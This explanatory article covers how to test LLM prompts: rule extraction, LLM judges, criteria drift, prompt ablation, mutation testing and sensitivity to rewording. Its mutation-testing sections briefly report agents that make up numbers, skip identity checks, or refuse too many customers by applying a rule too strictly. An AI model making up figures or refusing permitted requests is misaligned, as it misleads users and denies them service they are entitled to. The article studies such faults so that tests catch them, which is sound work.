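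Sharma and colleagues also used an LLM judge to check whether each extracted rule was *grounded*, meaning present in the prompt, and 89% were. They treat a high share as a sign of quality because they don't want tests for rules that aren't in the prompt. But the other 11% may be the most informative for finding hidden assumptions. One prompt was for extracting company names, people's names and topics from a text and listing them under fixed labels. One rule extracted from this prompt required every label to appear even if there was nothing to put under it, a case the prompt didn't cover.

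An ungrounded rule may be the model's invention or a requirement that the author forgot to write down. The tool can't distinguish the two, but the author usually can. If the refund prompt produced the rule "the amount is 0 when the email gives no figure", the author would see that the prompt needed an instruction for such emails. The rule would show only how the extracting model filled the gap, and another model might fill it differently.

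### How well the generated tests work

Sharma and colleagues tried PromptPex on 22 prompts and four models. They also wrote a baseline, a single prompt that asked a model for valid, varied and challenging test inputs without extracting any rules first. They judged a set of tests better if it led to more non-compliant outputs.

PromptPex consistently did better than the baseline by this measure. In an earlier round with eight prompts, it produced 5.5% more non-compliant results on average. The advantage was clearest on GPT-4o mini, the model that broke the rules least often in that round, because the baseline tests rarely made it fail. Small models such as Llama 3.2 1B failed often with either set of tests.

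The baseline's most inventive test for the part-of-speech prompt used "12" as the word, which isn't a valid input. PromptPex made up words such as "shenative" and placed them in otherwise normal sentences. For a prompt that sorts news into categories, it wrote a headline about Google's progress in quantum computing, which fits both technology and business. Sharma and colleagues credit the rules and inverse rules with steering tests towards borderline cases like these. The input specification limits this steering, because the obvious ways to provoke an "Unknown", such as a number or an empty string, aren't valid inputs.

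The score counts failures reported by the judge, not confirmed faults, so some of them may not be real. A generator could score well by producing inputs whose outputs the judge wrongly marks as failures. An overly strict judge wouldn't explain the whole difference between the two sets of tests, because the same judge graded both.

Withholding the input from the judge causes a bigger problem. A model that returned "Unknown" for every word would pass the entire part-of-speech suite, because the judge could not check whether one of the listed tags fit the word. The quantum computing headline is a hard input because its category is debatable, but either category would comply with the prompt. A model would fail that test only by naming both categories or adding a remark.

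Judges also make mistakes about outputs they can check. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a model judged formal specifications, which are exact statements of what a program should do. It accepted 49 (26%) of the 191 specifications that concrete test cases had shown to be wrong, but rejected only 26 (8%) of the 336 that had passed. If judges of prompt outputs err in the same direction, a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

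*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of grading criteria for answers to medical questions without changing the answers. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it reversed in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma and 32.2% for LLaMA, two families of open models. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been poor, though the researchers checked a selection by hand. The low figures suggest a judge may be responding to how good an answer looks overall and paying little attention to the criterion.

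Sharma and colleagues ran each test once per model. With random sampling, one failure can't show whether a model breaks a rule regularly or one time in fifty. They also left out conversations, and prompts that use retrieved documents. Microsoft, where most of the team works, has since extended the method to conversations and tool-using agents under the name Agent-Pex.

PromptPex can now test for correctness to a limited extent. According to Microsoft's *Automated Test Generation*, a developer can have a chosen model write the expected output for each test, then compare other models' outputs with it. This works if the chosen model is right. If it assumes that "the 40 I paid" means dollars, every output that makes the same assumption will pass.

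### Missing requirements are missing from the tests too

A generator that works from the prompt has little chance of testing what the prompt leaves out. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) measured the size of this problem for code, where a trusted program could supply the right answers. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 short descriptions of eight programming tasks and had it derive a list of rules from each, then write one test per rule. They ran the tests on programs that Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had written earlier from the same descriptions.

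| What the test writer had | Bugs caught | Correct programs wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written by a person | 100% | 0% |
| Rules derived from the task description | 47% | 0% |
| Derived rules, after a request for error and boundary cases | 100% | 33% |
| No rules, but instructions to try edge cases | 100% | 0% |

One task was to write `clamp`, a function that forces a number into the range between a lower and an upper limit. The programs failed when the lower limit was above the upper one, a case the human's list included a rule for. The derived list covered equal limits, which are harmless, but not reversed ones. For a function that reads Roman numerals, all five derived rules were about valid numerals, so no test used an empty string.

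Asking for error cases filled these gaps, but the model's expected results for them were guesses. Its tests required Roman numerals to be capitals, so they rejected programs that correctly read "iv" as 4. Across the eight tasks, a person needed to add or correct only five rules, which was little work once someone had identified them.

In the last row, the same model caught every bug without any rules, which weakens the case for rule-based generation. Writing one test per derived rule apparently led the model to test mainly what the description said. PromptPex beat a baseline without rules, but the score counted only violations of the prompt's own instructions, which are what derived rules cover.

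Writing more tests doesn't make up for missing rules either. Haeri and Ghelichi also used tasks whose edge cases come from published standards, such as the format of internet addresses. One set of tests written without the rules caught 9 of 29 bugs, two sets together caught 15, and eight sets together still caught 15. One set based on the documented rules caught all 29.

Prompts probably suffer from this at least as much as code does. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for PromptPex warns that vague prompts give poorer results and that inaccurate rule extraction can produce incorrect tests, so the tool is weakest on the prompts that most need testing. Yang and colleagues found that models meet unstated requirements much less reliably than stated ones, but a test suite derived from the prompt mostly omits the unstated ones. A developer can plant faults in the prompt to check whether a suite detects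 them (prompt mutation), but this method can't remove a requirement that the prompt never stated.

### Real cases and hand-written checks

Records of real use are a good source of requirements that the prompt lacks. Microsoft's *Build a prompt set and assertions for an eval* recommends support tickets, usage logs and incidents in which an output led someone to do the wrong thing. It advises against tidy examples written by the team. It counts three rewordings of one request as a single scenario. A new scenario needs a different context, such as missing information or two sources that conflict.

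The shop's staff have already dealt with its old emails, so the accounts record how much each customer got back and in which currency. The emails give the developer realistic inputs, and the accounts give the correct answers, except where staff made a mistake.

If there is no such record, a developer can write *assertions*, which are checks that an output either passes or fails. Microsoft gives "Doesn't assign an owner unless the source names one" as a good assertion and "Sounds professional and accurate" as a bad one, because two reviewers could easily disagree about the second. Before using an assertion widely, a developer should check that reviewers agree on it, that it separates good outputs from weak ones, and that it works on outputs other than those that inspired it. For the refund prompt, "The output is valid JSON" would not separate good outputs from weak ones if all of them were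 valid JSON.

Microsoft also says that an automated grader should be able to apply an assertion using only the output. Its own example of a good assertion doesn't follow this advice, because the grader must check whether the source names an owner. The grader also needs the email to apply the refund prompt's most useful assertion, "the amount is null unless the email states a sum". It seems better to give the grader the input than to give up such checks.

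Code can check some assertions without a judge. Sharma and colleagues tried turning their extracted specifications into programs that generated up to 100 random inputs per prompt and checked the outputs. This failed for open-ended tasks such as rewriting a paragraph, where the code could check little more than whether the names in the original were still present. Another option is to check how the output changes when the input changes (a metamorphic relation), which doesn't require knowing the right answer for any single input.

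### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that developers often don't know what they want before they look at the outputs, though all of the above assumes they do. Their paper, *Who Validates the Validators?*, presents EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 reads a prompt, suggests criteria and writes several candidate checks for each, either as code or as instructions for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user marks some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks.

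Nine practitioners used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The prompt asked for up to three well-known people or things mentioned in a tweet, with a sentence about each, and told the model not to extract hashtags. Most participants thought the suggested criteria were a good start, but five changed their criteria as they read outputs. The researchers called this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they arrive at those criteria partly by grading.

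Participants sometimes added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output. One person who graded outputs before choosing criteria reported finding "some rules that aren't included in the prompt". They also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns.

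The hashtag rule shows that people can interpret a short criterion differently. One participant thought that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the output shouldn't mention Nike at all. Another wanted Nike in the output but without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same code, which looked for a hash sign, so it suited only the second participant. Marking more outputs would not have helped the first, because every candidate check used the same interpretation.

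Drift can mean that a developer has discovered a real requirement, as with the rules missing from the prompt. It can also mean that the developer has lowered the standard to match what the model produces, as may have happened when "all" proper nouns became "most". It is hard for the developer to tell which has happened, but they can at least write down why a criterion changed and regrade the earlier outputs under the new version, so that old and new scores are comparable.

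Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle, because the criteria depend partly on the outputs and a new model produces new outputs. Their study of nine people working for under an hour on one task can't establish that. Criteria for refund amounts would probably settle quickly, because the shop has a definite policy to find out, while criteria for a polite tone might keep changing for years.

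The researchers also compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that picks criteria without consulting anyone. They scored each set of checks by its coverage *C*, the share of bad outputs it fails, and its false failure rate *F*, the share of good outputs it wrongly fails:

alignment = 2*C*(1 − *F*) / (*C* + 1 − *F*)

On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks had 73% coverage and SPADE's nine had 49%. Both had a false failure rate of 39%, which gives alignments of 66% and 54%. On 84 medical transcripts, both tools had an alignment of 48%. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria and also graded the outputs, which gave its checks an advantage, but they still wrongly failed more than a third of the good product descriptions.

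### Later work on criteria

Researchers have since tried to automate the revision of criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) had a model compare pairs of outputs during training and add criteria as new weaknesses appeared. The new criteria included providing evidence and not padding answers with long lists. *RubricCraft* (2026) names EvalGen as its closest precedent. It also lists several recent benchmarks that use written criteria as ground truth, which requires someone to settle the criteria beforehand.

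Letting a model rewrite the criteria can make them worse. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that adding short examples to human-written criteria improved agreement between LLM judges and people, but having a model expand or rephrase the criteria reduced it by 15–20%. The paper suggests that the rewriting changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a more careful procedure, which split criteria into small parts, found the parts on which five LLM judges disagreed most, and had a model clarify those. The judges then agreed more often with one another, but no more often with people. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that their verdicts are right, since they may all have misread the criteria in the same way.

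Revising criteria can work when people check the result against known failures. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes LLM judges at the education company MagicSchool that raised too many false alarms. After edits that made the criteria simpler and less ambiguous, the judge for student safety flagged 0.24% of benchmark outputs, down from 1.41%, and still caught every case in a separate pool of egregious failures. Without that pool, the drop could equally have meant that the judge was missing real problems. The shop's developer could do the same on a small scale by keeping a dozen outputs with wrong amounts or currencies and running the grader on them each time a criterion changes.

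## Removing and altering parts of the prompt

Once a prompt has a set of tests, a developer can deliberately change the prompt and rerun the tests. Deleting a line shows whether the prompt's behaviour depends on it, provided the tests can detect the difference. A developer can also check the tests themselves by introducing a fault that changes the outputs and seeing whether any test fails. The same edit can serve both purposes. If a developer deletes a line and every test still passes, the line may be unnecessary or the tests may be too weak, and that result alone can't show which.

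### Deleting one line at a time

The simplest procedure, known as *ablation*, is to delete one line, run the tests, put the line back and move on to the next. It gives misleading results when two lines have the same effect. Suppose the shop's developer has added two lines to the refund prompt, either of which alone stops the model from adding introductory remarks.

| Added lines in the prompt | Does the output have an introduction? |
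|---|---|
| "Reply only with JSON" and "Write nothing before or after the JSON" | No |
| Only "Reply only with JSON" | No |
| Only "Write nothing before or after the JSON" | No |
| Neither | Yes |

If two lines of a prompt specify the same output format, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look useless, but removing both breaks the program that reads the output. Lines can also depend on each other. If one line defines "full refund" and another says when to give one, deleting either spoils the same outputs, so each seems responsible for the whole effect. Testing every pair of lines would reveal both problems, but a prompt of 20 lines has 190 pairs.

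Deleting a line also shortens the prompt, which can affect the model regardless of what the line said. *VibeMemBench* (2026) studied records of past work that coding agents receive as extra text. Deleting the lines that resembled stray instructions gave 0.60 more successes per four attempts, but deleting the same number of other lines, chosen at random, gave 0.48 more. The experiment therefore didn't establish that the stray instructions had caused the harm. A developer who finds that a deletion improves results should compare it with deleting unrelated text of about the same length.

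### Finding a minimal prompt

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, shortened a prompt with *delta debugging*, an algorithm that programmers use to find the smallest part of a file that still triggers a bug. Their prompt told a model to turn descriptions of programming tasks into logical formulas. It was 1,749 characters long, and most of it was a worked example. The algorithm goes as follows:

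1. Divide the text into two parts and try each part alone.
2. If one part alone preserves the behaviour, discard the rest and start again from step 1.
3. Otherwise, try leaving out each part in turn. If the behaviour survives, make that cut permanent and continue with what is left.
4. If no cut works, divide the text into twice as many parts and repeat, until the parts can't get any smaller.

The result is *1-minimal*, meaning that removing any single remaining piece would lose the behaviour. Because the cuts accumulate, if two lines are redundant with each other, the algorithm would delete one and then have to keep the other. The order of the cuts determines which line it keeps, so the deleted line wasn't necessarily the worse one.

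Delta debugging may not find the shortest prompt that works. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) explains that the method assumes that if some pieces of an input produce an effect, adding more pieces won't remove it. Prompts can violate this assumption. Yang and colleagues found that stating one requirement sometimes reduced compliance with another.

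Alfageeh and colleagues used an algorithm that accepted a cut only if the model still produced the same formulas as it had with the full prompt. The formulas had to match for two test inputs, each with two task descriptions, and again in a repeat run.

They tried six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each at two temperatures. The algorithm removed 65.3% of the characters on average, but how much of a prompt is necessary depends heavily on the model. The share removed ranged from 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B, which needed only 223 characters.

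It also depends on the criterion. In the researchers' illustration, the algorithm removed the task description and all the closing instructions, including one against adding explanations, and kept mainly the labels and formulas from the worked example. The criterion apparently compared only the formulas, so an output with an unwanted explanation could still have passed.

The researchers ran each shortened prompt ten more times on the model that had produced it. At temperature 0, four of the six models matched the original formulas every time, and at 0.5, three did. Qwen-2.5-72b left a condition out of two formulas, although its prompt had passed both checks during the search. A search that tries many candidates and checks each only twice will probably accept some unreliable ones, so a developer should test the final version again with fresh runs.

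### Shortened prompts on other models

Alfageeh and colleagues also ran every shortened prompt ten times on each of the six models. That gives 30 pairs in which one model's prompt ran on a different model.

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with usable output | 22 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Average accuracy in those pairs | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Average if the other pairs count as zero | 57% | 70% |
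| Pairs with perfect accuracy | 8 | 7 |

The shortened prompts that worked best on other models were mostly the longer ones. At temperature 0, the prompt shortened for gemma-2-9b-it had about 90 tokens and averaged 96.7% on the other five models. The one for Qwen-2.5-32b had about 63 tokens and worked on none of them. The researchers think that heavy shortening removes text that one model can do without but others need. This pattern is plausible but not established, since the test covered one task and six prompts at each temperature. The models are also much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026.

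A developer who may change models has a reason to keep some lines that look unnecessary. Running a prompt on a second model is also a useful way to look for hidden dependence on the first.

In *SkillReducer*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) used delta debugging on *skills*, which are files of instructions that a coding agent can load. Each skill has a short description that helps the agent decide when to load it. A model split the description into clauses with one idea each, because a sentence often contains several ideas and a single word rarely contains a whole one. The algorithm then removed clauses as long as a model could still pick the right skill from a list that included similar ones.

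That quick check was sometimes too lenient. Gao and colleagues therefore tested the shortened descriptions in the real agent and, if the agent failed to load the skill, put back up to three clauses or restored the original. Descriptions became 48% shorter on average. The quality of the agent's work rose by 2.8%, but the researchers had also reorganised the main instructions, so the gain can't be attributed to the shorter descriptions alone.

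### Planting faults

Software engineers have long judged tests by putting small faults into a program and counting how many the tests detect. They call each faulty version a *mutant*, and the method *mutation testing*. In *prompt mutation*, the developer puts the fault into a prompt instead. The result is the *mutation score*:

mutation score = detected faults / valid faults

A fault is valid only if it changes the model's output. If replacing "refund" with "money back" changes no output, no test could detect the replacement, so missing it shouldn't count against the tests.

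*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent writes tests from a specification and a second edits a prompt until it passes. A third agent, which doesn't see the tests, introduces faults into the finished prompt. It works from a list of five to seven mistakes per specification, such as letting customers skip an identity check. Rehan calls this *semantic mutation* because the agent starts from a mistake in behaviour and writes a believable prompt that would cause it. Ordinary mutation tools make mechanical edits instead.

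The system checks each faulty prompt with an *activation probe*, a separate test case designed to trigger the mistake. For a missing identity check, the probe could be a request to cancel an order without proof of identity, to test whether the agent cancels it. If the mistake doesn't appear after five attempts, the system excludes that fault from the score. In the experiments, 87% of the intended faults took effect.

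Rehan tested four kinds of agent, for customer support, data analysis, technical incidents and expense claims. Each agent had an original and an expanded specification, and Rehan ran three trials of each, 24 in all, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role. Only the 18 trials that produced a prompt that passed all its tests have mutation scores. The average scores for the four original specifications ranged from 86% to 100%, and every expanded specification scored 100%.

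The undetected faults are more useful to a developer than the averages because each one shows a specific test that needs to be written. In one of three trials, the tests didn't detect that the data-analysis agent had made up numbers. In both successful trials of the original incident agent, they didn't detect that it had skipped looking up the written procedure.

The scores may be too high for several reasons. Rehan acknowledges that some of the excluded faults could be real blind spots. The agent that writes the tests also receives the list of mistakes as part of the specification, so it may have known what to test for. A fault counted as detected if even one test failed. If a prompt has 40 tests and each fails by chance 1% of the time, at least one will fail in about 33% of runs (1 − 0.99⁴⁰), even with no fault in the prompt.

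### Allowing for random outputs

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes a statistical way to separate the effect of a fault from chance. The framework alters prompts in four ways:

- It replaces an important word with a synonym.
- It changes the order of the instructions.
- It inserts irrelevant text.
- It deletes an instruction.

The first three should make little difference to a good prompt's outputs. If one of them does change the outputs, the prompt is brittle, and the tests should detect that. Deleting an instruction, however, should usually change the outputs.

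AgentAssay runs each test many times on the original and altered prompts. It calculates a range of plausible values for the true pass rate (a 95% confidence interval) and compares it with the rate the developer requires. The verdict is a pass if the whole range is at or above the required rate, a fail if the whole range is below it, and inconclusive otherwise. If the required rate is 85%, for instance, 45 passes in 50 runs are inconclusive because the range is about 79% to 96%, but 180 passes in 200 runs are enough for a pass.

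A fault counts as detected if any test meets one of three conditions:

- The verdict changes.
- The pass rate changes by more than a set amount, and by more than chance would easily explain.
- The outputs differ measurably in some other way, such as the number of steps the agent takes.

A few runs are seldom enough for the second condition. Suppose the original prompt passes all ten runs and the altered one passes seven of ten. If the alteration had no effect, all three failures would still fall on the altered prompt about 11% of the time. With five failures, the chance is 1.6%.

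The last condition is too lenient for judging tests. AgentAssay can count a fault as detected because the agent takes more steps, even if every test still passes and a developer who looks only at passes and failures would miss it.

AgentAssay has not yet been shown to find weak tests. Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models and three kinds of task, some of them labelled as mutation analysis, but reports no mutation score. Pass rates stayed at 100% in the main comparison of methods. Experiments with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation.

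### Faults that an average hides

Many teams watch a single overall pass rate, which can hide even a serious fault. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, planted seven faults in an airline's customer service agent. A fault counted as detected if the overall pass rate fell by more than ten points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. The 50 hand-written tasks detected none of the seven faults, and 90 generated scenarios detected one, which was an instruction to transfer every customer to a human.

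Simple arithmetic explains many of the misses. If a fault can affect only *b* of the tests that used to pass, out of *N* tests in all, the largest drop it can cause is

*b* / *N*

One fault removed the agent's tool for cancelling reservations. Only three of the 50 hand-written tasks both needed that tool and had passed before, so the fault could lower the pass rate by at most six points. All three failed, but chance changes on other tasks raised the total from 25 passes to 27, so the broken agent appeared slightly better than the working one. The three earlier passes were also unreliable, since two of them didn't recur when Yadav reran the original agent.

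Another fault deleted the airline's 24-hour cancellation rule from the prompt. None of the generated scenarios covered the rule. On the 13 hand-written tasks that did, the pass rate rose by 31 percentage points, because the original agent had applied the rule too strictly and refused too many customers. The deletion revealed a problem in the prompt as well as a gap in the tests.

Yadav recommends scoring each requirement separately. If four of the shop's 100 test emails involve a missing amount, the developer should look at the results for those four, because failing all of them would lower the overall rate by only four points.

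Yadav's tests did far worse than Rehan's, but the two results aren't comparable. Rehan required one failed test, while Yadav required a large fall in the average. Rehan's prompts had also passed all their tests beforehand, but the airline agent had passed only half the hand-written tasks.

Missing prohibitions are particularly hard to notice. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) planted 1,084 faults in ten multi-agent systems. They ran each test three times and used the majority result. Their three test sets, built to resemble common practice, detected 27–38% of the faults that erased an agent's instructions, but only 19–28% of those that removed a ban on using a tool. Agents rarely do what the ban forbids even after it is removed, so ordinary requests don't reveal that it is missing. If the refund prompt said "never refund more than the customer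 paid", testing that line would require an email asking for more.

### Deleting "Reply only with JSON"

Suppose the refund prompt now contains only one of the two added lines, "Reply only with JSON". The developer deletes that line and runs the prompt on 100 emails, and every test passes. The model may return bare JSON by default, or some outputs may now begin with "Here is the JSON:" and no test checks for that.

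The developer can first try to parse each complete output as JSON. If any output contains extra text, the tests have missed it. If none does, the model didn't need the deleted line for these emails, but the tests might still miss a later introduction. To find out whether they would, the developer can replace the line with its opposite, "Introduce the JSON with a short sentence", and check a few outputs to confirm that the introduction appears.

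| Result with the opposite instruction | What it means |
|---|---|
| Introductions appear and a test fails | The tests check for extra text, and the model left it out by default |
| Introductions appear and every test passes | No test checks for extra text |
| No introductions appear | The fault didn't take effect, so the tests remain unexamined |

The last result is likely if the developer uses a feature that forces the output into a fixed format. The developer can then write an output that starts with an introduction and give it to the grader. This check is quick in any case because it doesn't involve the model. A common weakness is a grading script that looks for the first curly bracket and ignores everything before it, so it would pass an output that the shop's payment program can't read.

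If the tests do check for extra text, the developer can choose whether to keep the line. Even after a hundred clean outputs, the model could still add an introduction. The line is only four words long, so keeping it is a reasonable precaution, especially if the shop may change models.

PromptPex's inverse rules, which describe the opposite of each instruction, could supply similar faults for the rest of the prompt.

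### Limits of planted faults

Planted faults may not resemble the ones that occur in practice. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) reports that even in ordinary software, mechanical edits often fail to capture the variety of real faults. Real prompt faults can be harder to imitate, such as when a colleague adds a reasonable instruction that happens to weaken another.

Bhardwaj gives a formula for how well a mutation score predicts the detection of real regressions:

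P(detection) ≥ *τ* (1 − e^(−*δ*/*δ*₀))

Here *τ* is the mutation score, *δ* is the size of the regression's effect on behaviour, and *δ*₀ reflects the average effect of one planted fault. For a score of 0.9 and a regression with *δ* equal to *δ*₀, the formula guarantees only a 57% chance of detection. This guarantee assumes that tests that detect simple faults also detect complicated ones. Good evidence supports this for ordinary code, but Bhardwaj acknowledges that nobody has tested it at scale for agents.

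A high score also says nothing about requirements that nobody listed, such as the currency in the refund prompt.

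## Rewording and reformatting the instructions

Good tests should detect a planted fault because it changes the task. Rewording is meant to keep the task the same, so the outputs should stay the same too. If they don't, the prompt may be brittle, but the new wording might also have changed the meaning, or the grader might have marked a correct output wrong.

### The procedure

A rewording test has five steps:

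1. Choose a set of inputs and use the same ones throughout.
2. Write several other versions of the instructions, either by hand, with a language model, or with a program that varies the layout.
3. Check that every version asks for the same thing, and discard any that doesn't.
4. Run each version on every input with the same model and settings, and run the original twice.
5. Compare the results for each input as well as the overall scores.

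The second run of the original prompt shows how much the outputs vary when the wording stays the same. Only variation beyond that level is evidence that the prompt is sensitive to its wording.

Two versions of a prompt can get the same overall score but differ on individual inputs. Suppose two versions of the refund prompt each get 90 of 100 emails right. They might fail on the same ten emails, but if each fails on a different ten, the result changes for 20 emails while the score stays the same. The *flip rate* is the share of inputs whose result changes. The *spread* is the gap between the best and worst versions' overall scores.

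*TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that choose between fixed options, reports both kinds of measure. It uses five human-written paraphrases that keep the right answers the same, and a version that swaps the descriptions of the options, which should change the answers. Without a control like this, a model that ignored its instructions would look perfectly robust.

### Changing only the layout

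Layout is the safest thing to vary because it is the least likely to affect the meaning. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduces FormatSpread, a tool that varies layout automatically. It treats a prompt as a series of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a space for the text. It can change the label's capitals, the separator, the gap between fields and the way options are numbered, without changing the words. It could turn "Email:" in the refund prompt into "EMAIL -".

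Testing every format on every input would be expensive, so FormatSpread uses a method called Thompson sampling. For each format, it keeps a range of plausible accuracies based on the results so far. It draws a random value from each range, tests the format with the highest draw on the next small batch of inputs, and updates that format's range. Promising formats therefore get most of the tests. The tool spends half its budget looking for the best format and the other half looking for the worst. For formats *p_i*, inputs *D* and accuracy *m*, the result is an estimate of

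spread = max_i *m*(*p_i*, *D*) − min_i *m*(*p_i*, *D*)

Across 53 tasks and several models, with ten random formats for each task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. Later papers often quote the largest spread, 76 points, which came from the open model LLaMA-2-13B on one task. With GPT-3.5 and 320 formats, the median was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. The GPT-3.5 tests cost less than $10 per task on average.

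Spreads need careful reading because they can only grow as a tester adds formats, and randomness in the outputs inflates them too. If a prompt has a 90% chance of getting each of 100 emails right, the best and worst of ten runs of that same prompt would differ by about nine percentage points on average.

Sclar and colleagues also found that changing the format could reverse comparisons between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, switching to another format reversed the result by at least as much about 14% of the time. For most of these results, the researchers checked which permitted answer the model gave the highest probability. Comparing the start of the written output with the expected answer produced even larger spreads. A later dispute over whether the sensitivity was real centered on these two scoring methods.

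### Changing the words

Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) changed the wording itself. For *The language of prompting*, they wrote 550 prompts by hand, varying one grammatical property at a time, such as the tense or the modal verb. One model, OPT 30b, classified film reviews with 82.3% accuracy when the questions used "may" and 66.0% when they used "might". But changing the grammar sometimes changed the meaning too. "May you find this movie review positive?" sounds more like a wish than a question, so some difference in the model's answers is reasonable.

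In *State of What Art?*, a much larger study, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 produce about 5,000 paraphrases of the instructions for 25 tasks from two benchmarks. The model either reworded an existing instruction or described the task and then wrote new instructions from that description. A member of the team read every paraphrase and kept 90% of those for LMENTRY, a set of simple language tasks, and about 84% of those for BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

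Even without the bad paraphrases, small changes had large and inconsistent effects. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" reduced Flan-T5-large's performance by an average of 28% but improved the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46%. On one BIG-bench Hard task, T0pp ranked first of 11 models with one instruction and ninth with another. These are old and mostly small models, and the BIG-bench Hard scoring required the output to match the expected text exactly.

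### When a paraphrase changes the meaning

A paraphrase that changes the meaning of an instruction can make a model appear brittle when it isn't. Suppose someone rewords "Decide whether the customer wants a refund" as "Decide whether the customer should get a refund". If a customer admits to dropping a kettle and still demands the money back, the right answer may be "true" for the first instruction and "false" for the second. A model that follows both instructions perfectly would then give different answers.

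Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that people didn't need to check the paraphrases by hand. That makes sense for their purpose because they compared models using averages over about 200 paraphrases per task, and a few bad ones hardly affect such an average. Bad paraphrases matter more to a developer who tries ten and looks for the worst result. If 10% of generated paraphrases are invalid, a batch of ten has a 65% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and an invalid paraphrase may well get the lowest score.

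*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) describes such a mistake in an earlier, withdrawn version of its benchmark. Most of the instructions asked whether a text was accurate, but one asked whether it contained errors, so "YES" had opposite meanings. An LLM judge that answered both questions correctly was counted as inconsistent. The mistake came to light because every judge had almost the same flip rate. If a paraphrase causes trouble for every model a developer tries, the paraphrase is the first thing to check.

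For the rebuilt benchmark, a program checks that both versions allow the same answers, that each answer means the same thing in both, and that the wordings aren't nearly identical. These checks can't establish that "factually correct" and "accurate" mean the same to a reader. The researchers also had a model check for equivalence, but they didn't treat its unanimous approval as evidence because the check had drawn on the program that generated the prompts.

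Human checks can be more thorough. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) rewrote safety policies for *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* and had three people compare samples of the rewrites with the originals. A rewrite passed only if all three agreed that it hadn't changed how strongly each rule binds, what the rule covers, its exceptions, who has to prove what, the default decision, or how serious something must be to count as a violation. Of the rewrites meant to keep the meaning, 97% passed the first time.

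The shop's developer can use a quicker check, one that Yang, Hu and colleagues proposed for ambiguity. If anyone can think of an email for which the two versions call for different outputs, the paraphrase isn't valid. Sometimes the original is ambiguous. If two paraphrases reflect different readings of "how much", for example, the developer should clarify the original before testing more wordings.

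### How much of the sensitivity comes from grading

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from graders that fail to recognise correct answers. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve versions of the instructions for each. They graded the answers with the benchmarks' usual automatic methods and with an LLM judge that was given the correct answer. One benchmark had no automatic method, so only the judge graded its answers.

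For multiple-choice questions, the usual method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options. For questions about stories, it counts how many words the answer shares with the expected one, so "Fifty years" gets half marks if the expected answer is "50 years". The judge only had to decide whether the two answers meant the same thing.

The difference was largest for Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. With the usual method, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the twelve versions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 percentage points. This may be partly because some instructions told the model to begin with a phrase such as "I have chosen option", and others numbered the options instead of lettering them, so the probability of a bare letter could be a poor guide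 to the model's answer.

An overly generous judge could also have made the scores look steady. To check, three students graded 3,600 of the answers. They agreed closely with the judge on all the benchmarks except the one about stories, where agreement was more moderate. A lenient judge therefore doesn't explain most of the improvement.

A developer can also get steady results without using a language model as the grader, if they can write a script that accepts every correct form of an answer. The usual grading method for the mathematics benchmark recognises equivalent expressions, such as a fraction written in two ways, and its results were about as steady as the language model judge's.

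Older models' scores also varied less when the judge graded them. The standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 0.14 to 0.02. The 76-point spread came from a model in the same family, scored by a similar method, so grading probably accounts for some of that spread too. Hua and colleagues didn't rerun those tasks, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

Rankings of models improved less consistently than accuracy. The researchers scored how well the rankings from different prompt versions agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. For the four open models, the judge raised agreement from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. The paper's main figure for GPQA is 0.90, but that includes three commercial models, which were probably easy to rank above the small open ones.

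### What better grading leaves

Individual answers changed more than the averages did. According to the students' marks, all twelve versions produced the same result, right or wrong, for 73% of the questions overall and for only 52% of those from GPQA. The changes on the remaining questions largely cancelled out in the averages. These percentages are rough because the students graded only 50 questions per benchmark, with one model for each. Some of the variation on the mathematics questions may also have come from the worked examples, which changed along with the instructions.

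An average score that stays steady across rewordings is enough for ranking models, but a customer's refund could still depend on which of two equivalent phrases the developer chose.

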